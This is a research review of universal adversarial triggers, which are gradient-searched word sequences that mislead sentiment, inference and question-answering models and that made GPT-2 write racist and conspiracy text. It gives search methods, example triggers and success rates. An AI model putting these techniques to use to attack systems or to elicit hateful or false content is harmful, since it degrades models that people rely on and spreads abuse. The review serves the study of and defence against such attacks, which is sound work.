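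Larger beams improved the attacks on classifiers little or not at all, but considerably improved the attacks on question answering. The paper gives no reason for the difference, though trigger length may explain part of it. A word may be useful only next to particular other words, which can matter in a question-answering trigger of about ten tokens, including the fixed answer, but not in a one-word trigger.

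A later experiment found that beam search modestly helped attacks on classifiers as well. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the sentiment attack using the original code. Their trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 13.1% without beam search, and to 8.6% in their main run.

Su and colleagues improved the search by choosing candidates differently. They looked for passages that a search engine would return for many queries, which is also a universal objective because it averages over queries. The usual method picked one of the passage's 30 positions at random and tested 150 replacements there. If none helped, it could pick the same position again and repeat the same tests. Su and colleagues instead tested the five best candidates at each of the 30 positions, then the next five if none of those improved the passage. This took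 the same number of tests per step and produced more effective passages. In a search engine using the ANCE model, one added passage appeared among the top 20 results for 80.92% of test queries from the Natural Questions dataset.

### Models without a fixed list of word embeddings

The search needs a table of embeddings to choose from. ELMo, a language model that supplies embeddings to other models, has no such table for words, because it computes each word's embedding from the sentence around it. For example, "bank" gets one embedding in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about money.

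ELMo builds these embeddings from characters, however, and the characters do have fixed embeddings. Wallace and colleagues therefore searched for a made-up word of four characters, using only the 94 ASCII characters numbered 33 to 126, which are mostly letters and punctuation. This excluded unusual symbols such as "£" and the special markers ELMo uses for the start and end of a word, which a person could not type.

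GPT-2 has fixed embeddings, but its tokens are often pieces of words, so a trigger written out as text may not split back into the tokens the search tested. For example, if the search puts the pieces "un" and "related" side by side, the written trigger contains "unrelated", which GPT-2 may read as a single token.

After each replacement, Wallace and colleagues converted the trigger to text and split it into tokens again, so that the search continued from the tokens the model would actually receive. Their triggers for such models usually had only three to six tokens, and the change in splitting rarely affected the search.

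### Moving an embedding and finding the nearest word

Behjati and colleagues used the gradient in another way. Their search starts with random words and adds them to a training text. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each added word's embedding e, and moves the embedding along it:

z = e + α∇L

The search replaces z with the vocabulary word whose embedding has the most similar direction, then moves on to the next text. It does not run the model on several candidate words to see which works best. The step size α is positive for an untargeted attack and negative for a targeted one.

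They tested the untargeted attack on three classifiers trained on AG News, all using LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. The plain model predicts from its memory after the last word. The averaging model uses the mean of its outputs for all words, and the two-way model reads the text in both directions. The table shows accuracy after the attack adds words to the start of each article.

| Words added | Plain | Averaging | Two-way |
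|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.42% | 92.80% | 93.23% |
| 1 | 49.72% | 87.92% | 89.07% |
| 3 | 25.35% | 25.23% | 28.53% |
| 5 | 25.84% | 25.00% | 25.01% |

The accuracy drop from 93% to 50% highlighted in the paper's abstract came from a single word, "abandonware", and applies only to the plain model. One word had little effect on the other two models, but three words defeated all of them. Five words chosen at random reduced accuracy by only about 5%, so extra text alone does not explain the effect.

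The attack could not be expected to push accuracy below 25%, because the test set has equal numbers of articles in each of the four categories, and a model that puts every article in the same category is right a quarter of the time. Under attack, the plain model assigned most articles to Science/Technology. The attack was meant to cause any error, but in effect it found words that indicate that category.

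The targeted attacks followed the same pattern. Adding two words reduced accuracy to 28.14% when the target was Science/Technology, but only to 71.86% when it was Sports. Behjati and colleagues suggested that Science/Technology articles contain many technical words that rarely appear in other categories, so such a word is strong evidence for that label wherever it appears.

The position also mattered when the attack added only one word. The plain model's accuracy was 88.72% with the word at the end of the article instead of the start, and 92% with it in the middle. With five words, the position made hardly any difference.

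### Why Wallace and colleagues used the linear estimate

Wallace and colleagues also tried moving the embedding a small distance and switching to the nearest token. They found that the linear estimate converged faster, and used it for all their experiments. They didn't publish figures for this comparison.

The example with candidates A, B and C shows one possible reason. Starting from (0, 0), a step of size α against the gradient (0.5, −1.0) leads to (−0.5α, α). For any α below 0.5, the nearest embedding is still (0, 0), so the token doesn't change. At α = 0.8 the nearest embedding is B's, and at α = 1.2 it is C's. The result therefore depends on a step size the attacker has to guess. The linear estimate doesn't need a step size, and it ranks the entire vocabulary, which gives the search a list of candidates to test.

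Arockiaraj and colleagues later compared several methods on the same sentiment model. They measured its accuracy on positive reviews with a trigger meant to make them look negative, and on negative reviews with one meant to make them look positive.

| How the trigger was chosen | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| By hand | 37.8% | 47.2% |
| Small step, then nearest word | 68.0% | 39.0% |
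| Random words, keeping those with the best loss | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Linear estimate | 8.6% | 9.3% |

The linear estimate did best in both directions. For positive reviews, the nearest-word method did worse than writing "bad bad bad". But trying random words and measuring their effect did almost as well as the linear estimate, so much of the search's success on this task may come from running the model on candidates.

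Arockiaraj and colleagues also made the task easier than the original by letting the search use openly emotional words. Their best trigger against positive reviews was "sucks lifeless lifeless". Wallace and colleagues had used a list of sentiment words to exclude such results, because insults predictably make a review look negative. Random search probably finds a strong insult more easily than a neutral word with the same effect, so the gradient may matter more when a search excludes emotional words.

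On natural language inference, where the trigger is a single word, the choice of search method usually mattered even less. All three searches reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to below 1%. Random search was clearly worse in some other cases, such as making neutral pairs look like entailment, where it left accuracy at 10.4%, compared with 1.4% for both gradient methods.

### Changing embeddings without adding words

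Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, objected that added words are unlikely to preserve the grammar or meaning of the original text. They looked for a single small vector δ to add to the embedding of every token in every text:

maximise (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here N is the number of training texts, xᵢ + δ is a text with δ added to each of its embeddings, and ε limits the length of δ. Using the same vector for every token also allows δ to be applied to texts of different lengths, a problem that doesn't arise with fixed-size images.

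The attack targeted BERT, a language model from Google, which had been further trained as a classifier. With ε at 0.2, well below the average length of an embedding, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 58.5% on film reviews and from 91.8% to 49.9% on the task of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. On film reviews, a vector made from 10% of the training texts worked about as well as one made from 90%.

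Gao and Oates also trained a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary. This attack was weaker than the shared vector in nearly every test, and on the question task it left accuracy at 90.8%. It could have matched the shared vector by using the same vector for every token. It likely fell short because rare tokens appear too few times in the training texts for the method to find good vectors for them, whereas every token in every text helps to train a shared vector.

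The shift is small enough that, in the film review experiment, about 84% of tokens' five nearest neighbours stayed among the nearest five. But the attack does not produce text, so an attacker would have to change the numbers inside the model's computation.

Gao and Oates did convert some of the changes into words, by replacing one token in each sentence with whichever other token was nearest to its shifted embedding. They gave a few examples but no success rate, and the edits were no longer the same for every text. The examples come from a task in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In one, "the bears sniffed" became "a bears sniffed", and the model's answer changed from acceptable to unacceptable, which is correct because the new sentence is ungrammatical. Other examples are more convincing, such as an acceptable sentence that the model rejected after "a book" became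 "the book".

### Rewriting rules that keep the meaning

A year earlier, in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) had looked for changes that apply to many texts. They chose rules such as replacing "What is" with "What's" because they wanted to find errors that ordinary users might cause by accident. Their method needs only the model's answers.

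It begins with single sentences. Translation models convert a sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English, which produces a range of paraphrases. Each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x gets a score for how well it preserves the meaning:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

P(x′|x) is the probability that translating x into another language and back produces x′. The score divides this by the probability of getting x back. This makes scores comparable between sentences, since each paraphrase has a lower probability when a sentence has many good ones. The method keeps paraphrases that score above a threshold and change the model's answer.

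It then turns these paraphrases into general rules. If the model answers "What color is it?" correctly but gets "Which color is it?" wrong, possible rules include replacing "What" with "Which" everywhere, or only before a noun. A rule has to preserve the meaning in at least 90% of cases, so the method discards the broader one, which would turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" It then selects a small set of rules that causes errors on as many different sentences as possible, and a person decides which of them reveal real faults.

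Single rules changed far fewer answers than triggers did. Doubling the question mark at the end of a question made a question-answering model get 3% of its previously correct answers wrong. Replacing "is" with "was" made 4% of a sentiment model's correct predictions wrong, and most other rules affected 1% to 4%. For comparison, people who picked the best of five paraphrases for each sentence found one that preserved the meaning and fooled the sentiment model in 33% of cases.

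The low rates are partly due to the different aim. A rule applies only to texts that contain the words it replaces, and it has to preserve the text's meaning, while a trigger can go in front of any text and need not make sense. The rules also were not designed to produce any particular wrong answer.

Because the rules are general, developers can apply them to the training data and retrain the model. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with four rules for a model that answers questions about images and 16 for the sentiment model. Before retraining, both models made errors on 12.6% of texts changed by these rules. Retraining lowered the error rates to 1.4% for the image questions and 3.4% for sentiment, with no significant loss of accuracy on ordinary texts. The test used the same rules as the training, so it does not show whether the models also became more resistant to other rewordings.

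## 2019: Triggers against sentiment, inference and question-answering models

The effect of the triggers that Wallace and colleagues found depended heavily on the task and on the correct label.

### Sentiment analysis

The main sentiment model was a bidirectional LSTM that labeled 86.4% of SST sentences correctly. Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their triggers, but "zoning tapping fiennes" still cut accuracy on positive reviews to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

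Attacks that allow sentiment words can do more damage, as happened with the insults in the rerun by Arockiaraj and colleagues. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) attacked another SST classifier, a convolutional network, with two-word triggers. Accuracy fell to 2.8% when the target label was negative and to 0.2% when it was positive. One of their example triggers is the word "charming". HotFlip, which could change two words in each review, left accuracy at 90.1% for the negative target and 60.3% for the positive. Part of the triggers' advantage came from changing what the reviews said. After Le and colleagues discarded attacked reviews whose meaning had changed too much by an automatic measure, accuracy under the trigger attack was 30.0% and 28.1%, respectively.

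Wallace and colleagues also used single made-up words of four characters to attack a sentiment model with ELMo embeddings. The string "u^{b" reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and "m&s~" reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%. These meaningless strings had nearly as much effect as one real word had on the other model, whose accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46%.

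### Natural language inference

In natural language inference, the first sentence of a pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. Wallace and colleagues put one word in front of every hypothesis in SNLI. They searched for the word using the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model (DA). ESIM reads the words in order with an LSTM, while DA matches words between the two sentences and ignores word order. The table shows some of the best triggers for each label.

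| Correct label | Added word | ESIM accuracy | DA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 89.49% | 89.46% |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| Entailment | "championship" | 0.83% | 0.06% |
| Neutral | None | 84.62% | 79.71% |
| Neutral | "nobody" | 0.53% | 8.45% |
| Neutral | "sleeping" | 6.06% | 15.84% |
| Contradiction | None | 86.31% | 84.80% |
| Contradiction | "joyously" | 73.31% | 70.93% |
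| Contradiction | "impress" | 80.44% | 63.79% |

With "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, DA labeled 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. "Nobody" is a negative word and might really change what the sentence says, but that explanation doesn't apply to "championship", which led DA to label 98.40% of the same examples as neutral.

Contradictions were much harder to attack. The five best triggers lowered accuracy on them by an average of 8 percentage points for ESIM and 18 for DA. Nearly all the errors they caused were contradictions mislabeled as neutral. With "joyously" as the trigger, DA labeled 29.04% of contradictions neutral, up from 10.10%, and 0.03% entailment, down from 5.10%.

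### Question answering

For question answering, Wallace and colleagues attacked a simple version of BiDAF. They put a trigger containing the target answer at the start of the paragraph. The targets were "donald trump" for "who" questions, "january 2014" for "when", "new york" for "where", and a violent phrase for "why". One of the "when" triggers was "; its time about january 2014 when may did british".

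They searched on 2,000 examples held back from the training data and tested the triggers on SQuAD's development set. An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer matched the target exactly. They also tried inserting the target answer with no words around it, and replacing the answer inside a finished trigger without searching again.

| Question type | Questions | Full trigger | Target answer alone | New answer in the same trigger |
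|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 31.6% | 0.6% | 44.5% |
| Who | 1,109 | 48.3% | 13.8% | 40.8% |
| When | 713 | 44.0% | 28.6% | 45.3% |
| Where | 478 | 46.7% | 16.9% | 49.2% |

Without an attack, BiDAF gave exactly the right answer to only 32.3% of "why" questions. The seemingly low rate for these questions therefore means that, under attack, the model gave the attacker's phrase about as often as it normally gave the correct answer.

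Inserting a date alone misled the model on more than a quarter of "when" questions, so the search accounts for only part of the 44.0%. On "why" questions, however, the surrounding words produced almost all of the effect.

The other words in the trigger did not depend on the particular answer. Changing "new york" to "los angeles" or "january 2014" to "april 2015" slightly raised the success rate, and "jeff dean" worked almost as well as "donald trump". An attacker could therefore reuse someone else's trigger with a different answer.

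### Words that give away the label in SNLI

"Nobody" worked as a trigger because of how people wrote SNLI. Crowdworkers saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that many workers used the same shortcuts. An easy way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is there, or that the person is sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. Many of the photos showed dogs, which is probably why so many contradictions mention cats.

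These habits create dataset artifacts, patterns that predict the label but are irrelevant to the task. To measure them, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both sentences, but the classifier labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

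They then ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

A word that is equally common under all three labels has a PMI of 0 with each of them. A word that occurs only in contradictions, which make up a third of the data, has a PMI of log 3, or about 1.1, with that label, even if it occurs just once. To keep such rare words from topping the ranking, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, then has adjusted counts of 101, 100 and 100, and a PMI close to 0. A word that occurs 600 times, always in contradictions, has adjusted counts of 700, 100 and 100, and a PMI of about 0.85.

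Wallace and colleagues looked up their triggers in this ranking. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI, and all ten triggers they listed for that label were above the 97th percentile. The match was looser for triggers meant to produce entailment, such as "conspicuous", which was only at the 22nd percentile. Those attacks mostly failed, so the triggers matched the artifacts most closely where the attack was most successful.

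Such a match could be a coincidence, so they also took words with a high PMI for contradiction and used them as triggers without any search. "No", "tv" and "naked" reduced DA's accuracy on entailment examples to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%. This is the strongest evidence for the artifact explanation, because someone could have carried out the attack just by counting words in the dataset.

The giveaway words can also be recovered from the model without the dataset. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) started with a repeated "the" and used the gradient to change the words until the model confidently predicted a chosen label. They then ran the trigger search on 400 of these artificial examples. For ESIM, the search again returned "nobody", which cut accuracy on real entailment examples from 91% to 0.06%. An effective trigger could be found even without premises, just as most of the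 labels could be guessed without them. When the researchers generated only hypotheses, the search found "zebras", which cut accuracy to 0.5%.

PMI rankings do miss part of the problem. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, pointed out that a weak link between a word and a label can matter if the word is common. They used a test statistic that takes frequency into account:

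z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is 1/3 for SNLI. If a word has the same label half the time, its unsmoothed PMI is log 1.5 however often it occurs, but z is about 3.4 for 90 occurrences and about 34 for 9,000.

By this test, many ordinary words are artifacts, including "to" and "for", which point to neutral, and "there" and "near", which point to entailment. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to ALBERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on SNLI. The model's probability for a label was on average 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with a high z for that label than for words with a low z. Few of these words would work as triggers, so triggers are extreme cases of models' much wider sensitivity to single words.

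Later datasets have the same weakness. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested inference examples written by language models and found that classifiers could predict many of the labels from the hypotheses alone.

### Why entailment was hard to produce

Words typical of entailment rarely turned contradictions into entailments, although they should have if giveaway words explain the attacks. Singla and colleagues searched specifically for such words, and the most effective one they listed lowered ESIM's accuracy on contradictions only from 79% to 64%.

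Wallace and colleagues suspected that the models predict entailment mainly from word overlap, the share of words in the hypothesis that also occur in the premise. The same trigger is used for every pair, so its words cannot be chosen to match a particular premise.

The data encourage this shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested whether models had learned the shortcut, using pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. ESIM and DA, trained on a dataset similar to SNLI, labeled almost all of these pairs as entailments.

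A trigger may even work against itself by reducing the overlap. If all seven words of a hypothesis occur in the premise, the overlap is 7/7. Adding a word that is not in the premise reduces it to 7/8, or 0.875. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, measured how much such differences matter to BERT on SNLI pairs:

| Word overlap | Accuracy on entailments | Accuracy on other pairs |
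|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 0.8 to just under 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| Above 0 to just under 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% |

The strong preference for entailment exists only at full overlap, so a single unmatched word ends it. At very low overlap, the preference shifts to the other labels. This fits the result for "joyously", which nearly eliminated DA's entailment answers. But lost overlap can't explain the success of "nobody", because BERT still recognised 92.9% of entailments when one or two words in ten did not match.

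Word overlap also doesn't explain why contradictions were hard to turn into neutral examples, since a neutral hypothesis need not share words with its premise. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, suggested that contradictions already contain words that signal their label, and that these remain when a trigger is added. They counted 312 occurrences of the five words most typical of contradictions, compared with 128 for neutral examples and 57 for entailments.

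Giveaway words can only partly explain why contradictions resist triggers. The five words that Gururangan and colleagues ranked highest for contradiction appear in at most about 6% of contradictions. The rest must resist because of many weaker cues or something else, perhaps because the models really do recognise some contradictions. Nobody has separated these explanations by comparing how well triggers work on contradictions with and without giveaway words.

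### What the question-answering triggers relied on

Researchers knew much less about artifacts in SQuAD. Wallace and colleagues adapted the PMI ranking to measure how closely the four words on either side of each correct answer were linked to the type of question. Some trigger words ranked very high. "Because" had the highest PMI of all the words before answers to "why" questions, and "since" was near the top for "when". Other trigger words had no such link. One "who" trigger contained "how" before the target answer, although "how" never occurs in the four words before a real answer to a "who" question.

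They then built triggers from words with a high PMI, as they had done for SNLI. For each question type, they made 20 random combinations of the ten highest-ranked words and kept the one that worked best across five models. In another test, they shuffled the words around the target answer ten times, and in a third, they moved the original trigger to the end of the paragraph. The table gives the success rates on BiDAF. The original triggers here come from a search on two versions of BiDAF at once, so three of the four rates are lower than those given earlier.

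| Question type | Original trigger | Built from high-PMI words | Shuffled, average | Shuffled, best | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 37.4% |
| Who | 34.4% | 25.5% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 13.5% |
| When | 39.4% | 29.1% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 13.9% |
| Where | 42.9% | 19.9% | 34.8% | 40.8% | 31.6% |

High-PMI words noticeably improved attacks on "who" questions, where the target answer alone had succeeded 13.8% of the time. They added at most 3 percentage points for "when" and "where" questions and nothing for "why" questions. So although word association was enough to attack SNLI models, it does not by itself explain the SQuAD triggers.

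Wallace and colleagues concluded from the shuffles that order matters but that several orders work. This holds for three of the question types, but the "why" trigger lost most of its effect in every order they tried. In its original form, "because" and a colon come directly before the target phrase, as they might before a real reason, and most shuffles break up this sequence. For "who" and "where", the average shuffle kept about four fifths of the original effect.

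The other explanation they considered was type matching, in which a model selects any phrase of the right kind, such as a date for a "when" question. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question about when hackers got into an email system. The accompanying passage contains only one date, so a model can find the answer without understanding the rest of the question.

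To test this, Wallace and colleagues reduced every question to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". BiDAF then gave the target answer contained in the trigger for 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0% of "why" questions.

The test supports type matching, but it also removes everything that might lead the model to the correct answer. Sugawara and colleagues found that BiDAF answered 67.9% of complete SQuAD questions exactly right, but only 7.0% when given only the first word. The model therefore uses the other words, and they protected it from the triggers on more than half of the complete questions. Wallace and colleagues reported no result for the target answer alone with the shortened questions, so we don't know how much the words around it contributed to the 100%.

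Type matching, as *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) defines it, identifies an answer only if the paragraph contains a single phrase of the right type. This is another reason it cannot be the whole explanation. Once an attacker adds a date to a paragraph that already has one, something else must determine which date the model selects.

Word matching may determine which answer the model chooses. Sugawara and colleagues found that 76.3% of SQuAD answers are in the sentence that shares the most words with the question, and that BiDAF did better on these questions than on the rest. Many of the triggers repeat the question word next to the target answer, as in "donald trump : who who who", which may imitate such a match. Type matching would also explain why a date or name on its own had some effect while the "why" phrase on its own had almost none, since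 reasons are not a recognisable type as dates are.

### Using triggers to examine a dataset

The SNLI results support using triggers as a research tool, as Wallace and colleagues had hoped. The search used no information about crowdworkers or their habits, yet it returned the same words that Gururangan and colleagues had found by counting. For a dataset whose artifacts are unknown, a trigger search could show developers which words to examine first.

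Verma and Agarwal used triggers to test whether the fault was in the data or the model. Adding trigger words to entailment examples cut the accuracy of ELECTRA, another pretrained model, from 90.23% to 25.78%. They then trained it briefly on 6,000 more examples, half of which had trigger words in front of the hypothesis. Its accuracy with triggers rose to 90.13%, while its accuracy on unaltered entailment examples fell by only about one point. This quick recovery suggests that the fault was in the original training data rather than the model's design. Because the test used the same kind of trigger as the extra training, the model may still have relied on other giveaway words.

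The sentiment triggers are harder to interpret, and Wallace and colleagues did not compare them with word statistics. Arockiaraj and colleagues later counted the words in SST, leaving out very common ones. "Comedy" was among the three most frequent words in positive sentences, which may explain its place in "comedy comedy blutarsky", but no published word count explains "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding the three frequent words, "good", "funny" and "comedy", cut accuracy on negative reviews from 89.3% to 44.2%, while the trigger search in the same study cut it to 9.3%.

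Which patterns count as faults is also debatable. Gardner and colleagues argued that even "amazing" should not determine the sentiment of a review, because a competent reader knows it can be sarcastic or negated. They accepted that relying on the word helps if the goal is only to sort real reviews accurately. On their view, the sentiment words that Wallace and colleagues excluded as too obvious reveal the same weakness as "nobody" does in SNLI.

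### Pretrained transformers

Transformers such as BERT, which learn from large amounts of general text before they are trained for a task, were already replacing the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked in these experiments. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), Subhash, Bialas and colleagues repeated the sentiment attack on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

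| Trigger length | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| 5 tokens | 2.4% | 10% |
| 10 tokens | 0.4% | 1.6% |

General pretraining did not make the model immune. The triggers were longer than the three words used in 2019, so we cannot tell from the figures whether DistilBERT was easier or harder to attack than the LSTM. Other pretrained models were more resistant. Singla and colleagues attacked a version of ALBERT that judges whether two sentences have the same meaning. Their three-word triggers cut its accuracy from 95% to 45% on pairs with the same meaning and from 80.9% to 61.6% on pairs with different meanings.

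Pretraining offers limited protection partly because a model can still learn shortcuts from its task data afterwards. Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT showed no bias toward either label before it had seen any inference examples. After training on only a few, it showed a bias toward entailment when the two sentences shared many words.

Subhash and colleagues also looked for a cause inside DistilBERT. They expected its attention mechanism, which controls how much each token influences the others, to give the trigger tokens unusually high weight, but the measurements were inconclusive.

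## 2019 to 2021: Triggers that made GPT-2 write toxic text

Wallace and colleagues had designed their triggers for classifiers and question-answering models to produce one fixed output. They reasoned that no trigger could make GPT-2 write the same sentence after every input, because a good language model continues each user's text grammatically. For GPT-2, they instead aimed for racist text in any wording.

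### A loss for a kind of content

They described the content with a set Y of example statements and searched for the trigger that minimises this loss:

E over y∼Y, t∼T of [ Σᵢ log(1 − p(yᵢ | t_adv, t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)) ]

Here y is one of the statements, yᵢ is its i-th token, t is a user's input, t_adv is the trigger, and p is the probability GPT-2 assigns to yᵢ after the trigger, the user's input and the earlier tokens of the statement. The formula sums one term per token, then averages these sums over all statements and inputs.

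The search is meant to raise each token's probability, p. The loss needs no minus sign because the logarithm applies to 1 − p, which shrinks as p grows. The term for a token is about −0.11 when p is 0.1, −0.69 when p is 0.5 and −2.30 when p is 0.9, so a lower loss means more likely statements.

The cross-entropy loss, −log p, also falls as p rises, but minimising it can select a different trigger. The slope of −log p is steepest for unlikely tokens, while the slope of log(1 − p) is steepest for tokens that are already likely. Suppose trigger A gives the two tokens of a short statement probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while trigger B gives both 0.5. The model would write the whole statement about 1% of the time after A and 25% of the time after B. Minimising the cross-entropy loss would select B, which scores 1.39 against 4.62 for A, but minimising the formula above would select A, which scores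 −4.62 against −1.39 for B. Wallace and colleagues gave no reason for their choice. The choice may matter little when the attacker wants typical content rather than exact sentences.

Because it is impossible to average over every racist statement and every possible user input, Wallace and colleagues first used racist tweets as the target statements and non-racist tweets as the inputs. They later got similar results with thirty hand-written racist statements, with an average length of ten, and no user inputs in the search. An attacker therefore needs very little data to define a target. Without user inputs, however, the search only makes the statements likely directly after the trigger, so any effect when a user's text comes in between is a by-product.

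### Results on the smallest GPT-2

Wallace and colleagues targeted the smallest public version of GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. The search returned six tokens, mostly disconnected pieces of words, followed by a plural noun for Black people. They used this trigger alone as the prompt and generated 100 texts, drawing each new token from the ten most likely. They judged 63% of the texts to be explicitly racist, and 98% to be about race, offensive or both. The trigger also worked on a version with 345 million weights.

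The researchers tested the noun alone as a prompt because it was the only clearly meaningful word in the trigger. Only 2 of the 100 resulting texts were explicitly racist. When they kept the rest of the trigger and replaced the noun with the name of another ethnic or religious group, GPT-2 still wrote egregious text. The word fragments were therefore essential to the attack, even though they mean nothing to a reader.

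The exact percentages are less certain. Wallace and colleagues labeled the texts themselves and acknowledged that such judgments are highly subjective. One text they labeled racist is a garbled news report about a politician's remarks on Black voters, which another reader might have categorized differently. The paper's appendix sorts the texts into four categories that should not overlap: 63% racist, 20% about race but not offensive, 25% offensive but not racist, and 2% neither. These figures add up to 110%. If the 25% should be 15%, the total would be 100% and the first three figures would add up to the 98% in the main text.

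The experiment also tested the trigger only as the entire prompt. The paper includes examples in which the trigger comes before a harmless user input such as "my mother", but it gives no success rate for them. For GPT-2, the only evidence that the trigger is universal is therefore these few examples.

### Toxic text without a trigger

Unlike later attacks on chat models, the trigger did not have to overcome refusals, because GPT-2 is a base model. Measuring the trigger's effect requires knowing how often GPT-2 writes toxic text in response to ordinary prompts.

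In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured the toxicity of GPT-2's output using about 100,000 sentences from web pages. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the Perspective API scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. They counted a continuation as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

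| Prompt | At least one toxic text in 25 | Average of the highest score in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.44 |
| Non-toxic half-sentence | 48% | 0.51 |
| Toxic half-sentence | 88% | 0.75 |

These rates are shares of prompts that led to a toxic text at least once in 25 attempts, while the trigger's 63% is a share of single texts, so they can't be compared directly. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 48% in 25 attempts would mean a risk of about 2.6% per attempt. The true average is probably higher, because some prompts are much riskier than others. Even so, the trigger very likely produced hostile text far more often than an ordinary prompt would.

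A precise comparison isn't possible because Perspective scores toxicity in general, not racism, and tends to overrate texts that mention minority groups. The non-toxic prompts were also atypical. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of toxicity, so half of their sentences were toxic as a whole. It follows from their counts that at least a third of the non-toxic prompts were the harmless first halves of toxic sentences.

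Some ordinary prompts worked much like triggers. Gehman and colleagues tried a large collection of sentences, without using gradients, and found 1,225 prompts that led each of five language models, including GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, to write at least one text with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic, but others were innocuous phrases that ended in an opening quotation mark or in words such as "full of".

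An attacker who wanted GPT-2 to write racist text could also have started a racist sentence and let the model finish it. Wallace and colleagues did not compare their trigger with such a prompt. The trigger has the advantage that most of it looks like nonsense, so a person or a simple word filter may not recognise its purpose.

### Steering the topic and the opinion

Finding one trigger for one kind of content does not show how easily an attacker could find others. In *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, Heidenreich and Williams (2021) repeated the search with the same settings on four topics: vaccine safety, human-caused climate change, the shape of the Earth, and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. They also tested whether a trigger could control the text's stance on a topic.

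The four topics were the claims that vaccines are safe, that human-caused climate change is real, that PizzaGate is real and that the Earth is flat. For each claim, they wrote one set of target statements supporting it, one opposing it and one mixing the two. The supporting set for a flat Earth included "the world looks flat so it is flat", and the opposing set included "the Earth is a round sphere". They made 50 triggers from each set and generated 20 texts with each trigger, for a total of 600 triggers and 12,000 texts. The table gives the share of texts that were about the intended topic.

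| Topic | Supporting statements, average | Mixed statements, average | Opposing statements, average | Best trigger from each set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 88% | 83% | 85% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Climate change | 85% | 86% | 73% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| PizzaGate | 17% | 50% | 39% | 50%, 95%, 90% |
| Flat Earth | 17% | 19% | 6% | 75%, 70%, 55% |

Almost any trigger from the search could make GPT-2 write about vaccines or climate change. The two fringe topics were much harder to trigger, although an attacker who made 50 triggers would usually find one that worked at least half the time. The figures for the best triggers are probably somewhat too high, because Heidenreich and Williams chose each trigger by its results on the same 20 texts they used to score it.

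Many of the triggers contained words from their topic, which makes it less surprising that GPT-2 stayed on topic. One flat-Earth trigger was "WTC theoriesclimate Flat Hubbard Principle", after which GPT-2 wrote that the Earth is flat and the sun is not a star. Other common pieces of the flat-Earth triggers, such as "Illuminati", were less closely related to the topic. Heidenreich and Williams suggested that these come from conspiracy theories more broadly, but this doesn't explain the many odd symbols and fragments. They reported no comparison with plain prompts on the same topics, so their results don't show how much better a trigger works than simply mentioning a topic such as vaccines.

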